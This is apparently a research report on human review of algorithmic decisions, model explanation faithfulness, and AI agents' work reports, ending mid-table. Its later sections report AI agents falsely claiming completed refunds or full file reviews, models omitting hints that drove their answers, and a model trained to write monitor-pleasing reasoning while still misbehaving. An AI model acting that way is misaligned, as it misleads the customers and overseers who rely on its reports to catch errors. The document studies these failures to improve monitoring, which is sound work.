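Workers on a county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool used public records to give them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home scored 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. A fault caused some database queries to return zeros wrongly, so some scores were too high or too low. Using data on 11,802 cases, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*,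 recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

The workers investigated 66% of the calls marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the tool had marked as mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of calls, compared with about 30% of other calls with the same displayed scores. If a call should have been mandatory, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if the score was more than 12 points too low.

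The visits that followed support the workers' judgment. Among investigated calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, more than half of those scored too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers were clearly not just following the tool. The evidence that they caught most of its mistakes is weaker, because they still investigated more than half of the calls it had wrongly marked as mandatory. Some of those calls may have deserved an investigation for other reasons. The corrected score is also only a better prediction and does not establish whether a child was in danger.

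De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did well. They could still hear the caller's account and open the original records, which were often correct when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so it is unclear whether newer staff would do as well. The tool did not explain its scores. A list of its inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

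The workers corrected many cases one at a time, apparently without realising that the errors had a common cause. The override rate would not have revealed that cause either. Workers closed 34% of the calls marked as mandatory, but often for good reasons unrelated to the fault, because the score was only one of the things they had to consider.

### Experiments with planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when available information contradicts it. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in the advice.

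*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

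Automation bias may not explain the whole difference. For those three patients, the doctors who received flawed suggestions also lacked the good advice that the others had, and the trial had no group without AI to separate the two effects.

A warning about specific cases seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with a newer version of ChatGPT, and three of the suggestions again contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each suggestion, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of its accuracy. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the suggestions (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

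Errors were far more common in these trials than they are in most reviewers' work. At the insurer, a reviewer would see 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so the reviewer might find it harder to stay alert.

Doctors also reject good advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 1,300 assessments of ear images. In 499 of them, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI system's. The doctors switched to the system's diagnosis in 395 of these cases, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were right. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, only 31.7% of their final diagnoses were right.

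### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

Some regulatory guidance calls for explanations of AI models' outputs so that users can catch mistakes. An experiment in 2022 and 2023 tested whether such explanations help. It asked 457 US hospital clinicians to assess the causes of breathing failure from patient descriptions that included chest X-rays. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

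| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did about 2.3 points better than those who did not. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have made no difference. Even a gain at the top of that interval would not have made up for the whole loss.

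Other tests of image-based explanations have found small benefits or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on patients with and without the disease, from 79.9% to 82.7%. But 20 of them did worse with explanations than with predictions alone.

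A language model's fluent explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations increased people's confidence in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording was changed to reflect how confident the model was.

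In a dermatology experiment with nearly 800 participants, the effect of AI assistance depended on the user's medical experience. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, for people without medical training, explanations from a language model improved diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. At those rates, the explanations would reduce overall accuracy unless the AI was right at least 62% of the time. Experienced primary care doctors kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong, while medical students were more likely to accept its mistakes. Even the doctors deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer before making their own judgment.

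*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that explanations often disappoint because they are useful only so far as they let the reader check that the answer is correct, and for most tasks no explanation makes this easy. Suppose the insurer's system refuses a claim because "the policy lapsed on 3 March after a missed payment". A link to the payment record would let a reviewer check the date in seconds, whereas a paragraph about how lapses work wouldn't help.

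The effort needed to check an AI's answer also affects how much people rely on it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the task was hard to do without them. People relied on the AI more when the explanations were difficult to understand, and less when they could earn a bonus for doing the task properly. Some overreliance therefore seems to depend on how much effort people choose to make, which an operator can influence through the time and incentives it gives reviewers.

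Providing sources is one way to make answers easier to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. Visible inconsistencies in an explanation also helped people recognise wrong answers, much as contradictory factors helped Lu's loan officers.

But a source can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The doctors also judged whether the citations supported the model's answer, and their judgments were closely related to what they did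 next.

| | Doctor saw support in a citation | Doctor saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row contains only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A doctor who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more willing to judge that the citation supported it. A citation can also be accurate when the answer is wrong. For example, the insurer's payment record could confirm that a customer missed a payment on 3 March, while a renewal letter elsewhere in the file showed that the policy was still in force.

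*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result in favour of written reasoning. The study randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, and collected 2,020 diagnoses. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

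The figures from Spitzer and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief output. The reasoning seems to have helped more by leading them to accept correct advice. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. When the researchers included only cases in which all versions of the output were right or all were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

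One format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, did make a large difference. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that the list looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models helped less experienced doctors, but biased answers removed much of the benefit, and extra reasoning did not fix this.

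### What to record

To learn from overrides, an operator has to know which ones were right and how many errors its staff accepted. Suppose the insurer's staff review 12,000 decisions in a year and override 600. Experts examine all 600 overrides and find that 120 were justified. They also need to check a random sample of the 11,400 accepted decisions, because errors that staff missed do not appear in the override log.

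If the experts check 400 accepted decisions and find 4 errors, the estimate for all 11,400 is 114 missed errors. That would mean the staff caught 120 of about 234 errors, or 51%. But the 95% interval for the missed errors runs from about 44 to 290, so the share caught could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. A useful estimate needs a larger sample, or one that oversamples doubtful cases and corrects for this with weights. The experts should receive overridden and accepted cases mixed together, without seeing the system's or the employee's decision, so that neither influences their judgement, as in blind double review.

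The insurer can estimate the staff's catch rate with less work by testing them on cases with known answers, as with its experts. If it put 100 old claims with deliberately wrong decisions into the review queue and staff caught 50, the catch rate would be 50%, give or take about 10 percentage points. The insurer would have to make sure none of those decisions took effect and the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones.

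The log should identify the reviewer, since the bail study found that only a minority of judges improved on the algorithm. But comparisons between individuals need many cases. If 10 of an employee's 50 overrides were justified, the margin of error on that 20% is about 11 percentage points. The log should also show which customers the overrides affected. In the Virginia sentencing study, judges departed from the recommendations by giving Black defendants longer sentences, a pattern that the total number of overrides would not show.

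The insurer can use the time of day and the length of the queue to check whether overrides get worse when staff are busy, as they did at the Chinese lender. If employees record an initial judgment before seeing the system's answer, the insurer can later count how often they gave up a right answer for a wrong one, as Chanda and colleagues did. If recording an initial judgment for every claim would take too long, the insurer could ask for one on a random sample.

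An employee's reason for an override helps the insurer decide what to fix. "The system misread the date" suggests a software fault, but "the customer sent a new document" does not, and "the rule is unfair" is a disagreement about policy. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan had participants decide on real $10,000 loans using an AI model's predictions of default. They were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation when an explanation revealed that the model penalised non-White or female borrowers. They were objecting to how the model reached its recommendation, whether or not its prediction was accurate. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants tended to avoid the explanations, so a lender that paid its staff this way might see fewer such objections.

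Finally, the insurer should link each override to what happened next, such as an appeal or a later finding that the claim was valid. Some overrides will have no later outcome to link. For example, a lender has no repayment records for applicants it rejected, so if it judged overrides only by repayment, it would see when its officers had been too lenient but not when they had been too strict.

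## Experiments on whether models give the true reasons for their answers

An employee who overrides a decision can give a reason for doing so, and an operator can also ask a language model for its reasons. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Operators can safely treat this text as a record of how the model reached its answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it names the real causes of the output.

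An output can be wrong even when its explanation is faithful and the reasons are good. Suppose a hospital's system recommends amoxicillin because laboratory tests show that the infection responds to it and the patient's record lists no allergies. These reasons are sound and did produce the recommendation, but the patient has a penicillin allergy that nobody recorded, and the drug causes a severe reaction. Even if the patient had no allergy, the explanation would not show whether the pharmacy dispensed the drug or whether the infection cleared up.

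Models often give faithful reasoning without a right answer, or a right answer without faithful reasoning. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two specialists judge chains of thought from four small or older models.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judged faithful | 605 | 189 |
| Judged unfaithful | 185 | 204 |

The answer was right in 76% of the cases where specialists judged the reasoning faithful and 48% of the others. Faithfulness was therefore some evidence of a right answer, but did not guarantee one. The specialists could not see the models' internal workings and relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps, so their labels may partly reflect how good the reasoning was.

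### The hint experiment

To test whether explanations are faithful, researchers add an influence of their own and check whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the cue.
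4. Check whether the explanation mentions the cue as an influence.

If the cue changes the answer to 200 of 1,000 questions and the explanation mentions it in 50 of those cases, the model scores 25%. The other 800 questions don't count, because an explanation doesn't have to mention a cue that didn't change the answer.

Some answers would have changed anyway, because a model's output is partly random. If 20 of the 200 changes were due to chance, a perfectly faithful model would score only 90%. Researchers often reduce this problem by making the model choose the most probable word each time.

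Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they rearranged the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, for example B. The models then tended to choose B for a new question even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Instead, the models argued in detail for the wrong answers.

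Those models are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not a sign of candour. Chen's team also rewarded models for exploiting hints during training. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

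### Results for newer models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using the same six types of hint as Chen's team. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The share of explanations that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did.

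These rates are mostly much higher than those from 2025, but part of the difference may come from how the explanations were scored. A person or another model has to decide whether an explanation treats the hint as an influence or merely refers to it. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points.

Young searched for keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that the final answers are short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, an operator that stored only the final answers would miss most of these influences.

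How often models mention a hint also depends on the type of hint. The models Young tested mentioned it only 53.9% of the time when it appealed to someone's opinion. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that reliably mentions one type of influence may therefore fail to mention another.

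Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025. The models mentioned the hint they were given in only 20.7% of trials. Excluding one model with very few trials, the rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are not comparable with Young's, because Mehta counted every trial with a hint, including those in which the hint had no effect on the answer.

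Mehta also tried to get the models to disclose hints more often. Telling them that somebody was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate only to 21.8%, an increase that could be due to chance. Directly instructing them to look for hints and report them raised it to 100%. But with the same instruction, the models appeared to report hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. The instruction also reduced their accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made them more likely to follow the misleading hints.

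The 68.2% is probably too high. Mehta's software counted any reply containing words such as "hint" or "notice" as reporting a hint, so a reply that correctly said there were no hints would have counted as a false report. The same flaw could have inflated the 100%. Even so, an operator can't assume that an instruction to disclose every influence will produce a trustworthy list.

After each answer, Mehta asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. In 99.4% of the standard trials, the models said they had noticed one. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. This doesn't follow, because the original question was still in the conversation, and a model could find the hint by rereading the question even if the hint had played no part in its first answer.

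### Evidence from inside the model

Hint experiments compare inputs with outputs. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that the model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table, in which one entry covered adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits in each column and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues point out that this description left out the lookup table.

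In another test, they gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation ending in 4, but its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach that answer. The addition example is less troubling because the model's answer was right and only its description was wrong, but both examples show that a model can present a standard method it did not use.

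A trace of a model's activations is only a hypothesis until somebody tests it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how Lindsey's team tested one for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The trace suggested that the model first identified Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the trace had been wrong, the change would probably not have had that effect.

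This is strong evidence, but each prompt takes a lot of human work. The researchers also have to train a more readable substitute to imitate the model, and their trace describes the substitute. An operator with thousands of decisions a day could not check its system's explanations this way.

### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's output unless somebody verifies it. They set four requirements:

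- Each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer.
- The answer depends on the reasoning, which is not a justification added afterwards.
- The text includes every critical cause of the answer.
- The steps are sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

The last requirement is looser than the others, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning truthfully.

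Models can also break these requirements without a planted hint. For example, a model may write in its chain of thought that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct length of 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the correction. Someone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. The researchers think such gaps are hard to avoid because a language model does many computations in parallel, while a text can only describe one line of reasoning at a time.

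They also examined how other researchers use chains of thought. Of 1,000 recent papers on the subject, 217 depended on the text being a faithful account of the model's reasoning. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did. A language model did most of the sorting from excerpts, so the overall figure is approximate.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to an earlier version of this argument, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint experiments treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any readable account of a large computation has to leave things out, and an explanation that omits a hint may be accurate about everything it includes.

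The researchers first repeated the standard experiment on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed it in every setting. They then put the failed explanations through other tests. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer for more than 20% of the failed explanations, and the highest rate was 60%. In those cases, the text had contributed to the answer. A hint can also influence the answer through the text without being mentioned in it. For instance, the professor's opinion may lead the model to write arguments for B, and those arguments lead it to choose B.

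Their main test for incompleteness uses repeated sampling. If the model left out the hint only because it was being selective, another attempt might include it. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the n responses that gave the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k responses includes at least one mention is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

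Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, this chance came close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra attempts made almost no difference for any model when the hint was hidden in formatting code or marked with black squares beside the answers.

The 90% can be much higher than the chance that a single response mentions the hint. If 13 of 100 responses mention it, the formula gives 91% for 16 attempts but only 13% for one. The single-response chance matters more to a customer whose claim the insurer refuses, because the customer gets only one explanation. The test shows that the model can sometimes report the professor's opinion, so asking several times may bring out an influence that one explanation leaves out. The test doesn't show this for the formatting and black-square hints. Some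 of the influences that operators worry about, such as a postcode or a tag in a file, may be more like those two hints.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava argue only that omitting a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete chain of thought can be useful, but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. For the insurer, "The policy had lapsed" may be a true but incomplete explanation, enough to find the relevant clause but not to show that the postcode had no influence.

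Chains of thought are also worth reading because, on hard problems, a model may need to write down its intermediate steps to reach the answer at all, so the text is part of the computation. Reading it can then reveal misconduct even if it is incomplete, and Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use it for monitoring. But this benefit could shrink as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can also make chains of thought less revealing. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor, and it learned to write harmless-looking text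 while still misbehaving.

### Testing an explanation by changing the input

An operator can often test a proposed cause without examining the model's activations. If an explanation is right, it should predict what happens when somebody changes the input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that does this automatically:

1. Give a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
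2. Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour in the responses.
3. Let it propose causes and test them by editing the prompt, collecting 30 new responses after each edit.
4. Have a separate judge check whether the results support the proposed cause.

In one case, a short function called randomNum had two parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so with the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B described the range as 2 to 9 and made this type of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The original names seem to have misled the model about what the code did.

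Such causes can be hard to guess from a response. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. Investigating a cause like this costs about $1 to $2, which is affordable for a recurring fault but not for every decision.

The experiments show that an edit changed how often the behaviour occurred, but not that the written explanation is complete. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of their explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they used only the measured effects of the edits to evaluate other methods.

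The researchers also tested whether a model has special knowledge of its own behaviour. They trained two models to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. This result does not support the idea that a model's account of itself deserves more trust than an outsider's, but the test covered only two small models, and earlier studies had mixed results.

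### Turning internal activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of several recent tools meant to make activations readable. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short description in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

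This reward does not require the description to be true. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can identify an internal state without correctly describing what the state does, much as a librarian can use a shelf number to find a book without knowing what it is about. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. This measures how closely the reconstructions match the activations, not whether the descriptions are accurate.

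Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked their main findings by other methods. In one case, a model was about to complete a rhyming couplet and, according to the description, planned to end it on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to "mouse", used the reconstructor to work out the corresponding change in the activation, and applied that change to the model. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time, so the plan was evidently real.

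Some of the tool's descriptions are harder to confirm. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6, they suggested that the model believed someone was evaluating it, although the model had not written this anywhere. Editing the prompts changed the descriptions in the expected direction, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the same results could occur if the activation represented only how artificial a prompt looked, not a belief about being tested.

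Karvonen and colleagues tested this tool and two others that read activations. Claude Opus 4.8 received a conversation and a proposed edit, and judged whether the edit would substantially change the model's behaviour, first with the conversation alone and then with the help of each tool. None of the tools improved its predictions. On Gemma 3 27B, the AUC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 depending on the tool and its settings, which is within the range expected from chance. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

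The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When editing the prompt did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included a statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tool have helped find secret behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, perhaps because such behaviours leave traces unrelated to the prompt.

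This negative result has limits. The researchers didn't allow tools that change activations, since using them would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. They also selected behaviours with clear causes that a prompt edit could test. An operator with access to the model can run such an edit without these tools. The tools would be most valuable where no prompt edit could identify the cause, such as when a model believes it is being evaluated but doesn't say so, but in those cases it is also hard to check whether the tools are right.

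Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitoring its models in operation. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey calls this approach promising but not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

### Explanations as hypotheses to test

An explanation can still save an investigator time by suggesting where to look. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The natural language autoencoder described the user as a Russian speaker, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. That led researchers to the training data, where they confirmed the cause when they found prompts that had been translated into English alongside replies still in the original language.

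Simpler methods may suggest the same causes. Karvonen and colleagues described this fault to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the cause. One model included the right cause in its first three guesses in all 10 attempts, and the other did so in 6 of 10. Finding a plausible explanation may therefore be easier than determining which of several is right.

The insurer could test its system's explanations in the same way. It could, for example, collect 200 refusals that the system attributed to a lapsed policy and rerun copies of the files, changing one detail at a time, without letting any of the new decisions take effect.

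| Change to the file | Refusals that became payments |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Policy shown as in force | 150 |
| Postcode changed to another area | 30 |

The unchanged files show how many decisions change by chance. The lapse clearly mattered, which is consistent with the explanations. In the 50 cases where the system still refused, another factor may have been enough to cause the refusal. The postcode also affected decisions, although no explanation mentioned it, and the insurer found this effect only because somebody suspected it. Before acting on the result, the insurer should check that changing the postcode did not also change other inputs, such as the flood risk that the system looks up for each address.

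These tests show what influenced the system, but not whether its decisions were right. To check that, the insurer needs outside evidence, such as its payment records and an expert's reading of the policy.

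## Comparing AI agents' reports with records of what they did

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually writes a work report, a statement of what it did and achieved. Work reports are easier to check than a model's explanations of its reasons, because actions leave traces in files, databases and logs.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a simulated customer service exchange in which an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the airline's database has no record of either. This is a false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the state of the system shows that it hasn't. The customer has no reason to complain until the refund fails to arrive.

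An end-state check would catch the error straight away because it examines the affected record, file or database rather than the agent's report. Here, software would look up the booking after the conversation and find no refund.

### How often agents claim success after failing

Advani studied 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The benchmark compares the final state of each system with the correct state, and 1,730 runs failed this test. Advani then searched the agents' closing messages for phrases that claimed completion or admitted failure. Human labels agreed with the search results in 91.5% of a sample of 200 failures. About a fifth of all failures remained ambiguous.

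False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and shop tasks, but only 3% in the phone company tasks. A likely reason is that the phone customer can check the result during the conversation. If the agent says mobile data is working again, the customer can look at the phone and reply that it isn't. An airline customer can't check the airline's database. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one of the three settings allows such checks and it produced 15 false successes. Phone support may also lead to more handovers to human staff, which Advani counted as honest failures.

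The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning text tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

Advani also examined AppWorld, where coding agents carry out tasks in simulated shopping, music and other apps. Some of these agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, agents had recorded "success" in 75.8%. The share was 65% for Amazon tasks, which require orders or payments, and 95% for Spotify tasks, which mostly involve reading. Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide when a task requires a definite change.

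The 75.8% is the share of failed runs that agents recorded as successes. It comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. It excludes runs in which the agent recorded no verdict, and two agent designs that recorded success whenever they finished.

### Reviews that skipped files

An end-state check can't show whether an agent read a file, because reading a file doesn't change it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares agents' reports with logs of their tool calls, the commands an agent uses to open files or run programs. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service's security, reviewing a cloud infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release.

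They ran 12 models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. That gave 1,140 runs. The files always fitted within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so lack of room can't explain why an agent skipped some. The researchers measured reading as follows:

1. For each file, find the lines that appear in no other file in the task.
2. Record everything that tools return to the agent, or to any subagents (helper agents that it starts).
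3. Count the file as read if at least one of its unique lines appears there. A file name or an attempt to open the file is not enough.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of unread files. That model's judgment affects how the reports are classified but not the number of unread files.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
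| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and disclosed the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Of these runs, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. At least 53% of the claims of a full review were false. This minimum (409 of 775) assumes that every agent that read something from all the files claimed a full review.

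Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file. The false claim didn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that disclosed a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of their runs were in the proof task, where defects were hardest to spot. So a candid report isn't a sign of better work, but readers can see from it that more checking is needed.

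An agent may have good reason not to read everything. A human security expert would also search a program for its risky parts and skim the rest. The scoring largely allows for this, because a file counts as read if the agent has read a single line of it, and an agent can disclose that it was selective. Of the runs that covered every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines, and none of these counted as misleading.

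The objection is stronger against the runs in which agents kept silent, because they made no false claim of a full review, but the instructions did ask them to report how they had chosen what to review. If silent runs are not counted as misleading, the share of incomplete runs that were misleading falls from 80.4% to 52.8%, and a different model looks best. Grok 4.6 claimed a full review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but kept silent in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 never kept silent but made a false claim in 59.0%, the lowest combined rate of false claims and silence for any model.

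In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of subagents. Requiring them generally led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This may be because the main agent repeats what its subagents tell it. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

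These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers designed the tasks to require thorough reading, after finding that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have affected how that model compares with others.

### Work reports in real programming sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents' ordinary work instead of designed tasks. They compared 435 work reports with the preceding conversations and tool records, all from sessions that developers of public software projects had chosen to log. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57.

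The researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because nobody had tested it. They left a claim unresolved if the records could not settle it, so the true share of unfaithful claims may be higher. The share may also differ in companies with private code, which the study did not cover.

The researchers analysed a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Some claims belong to more than one type.

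| Type | Share | What the report got wrong | Example |
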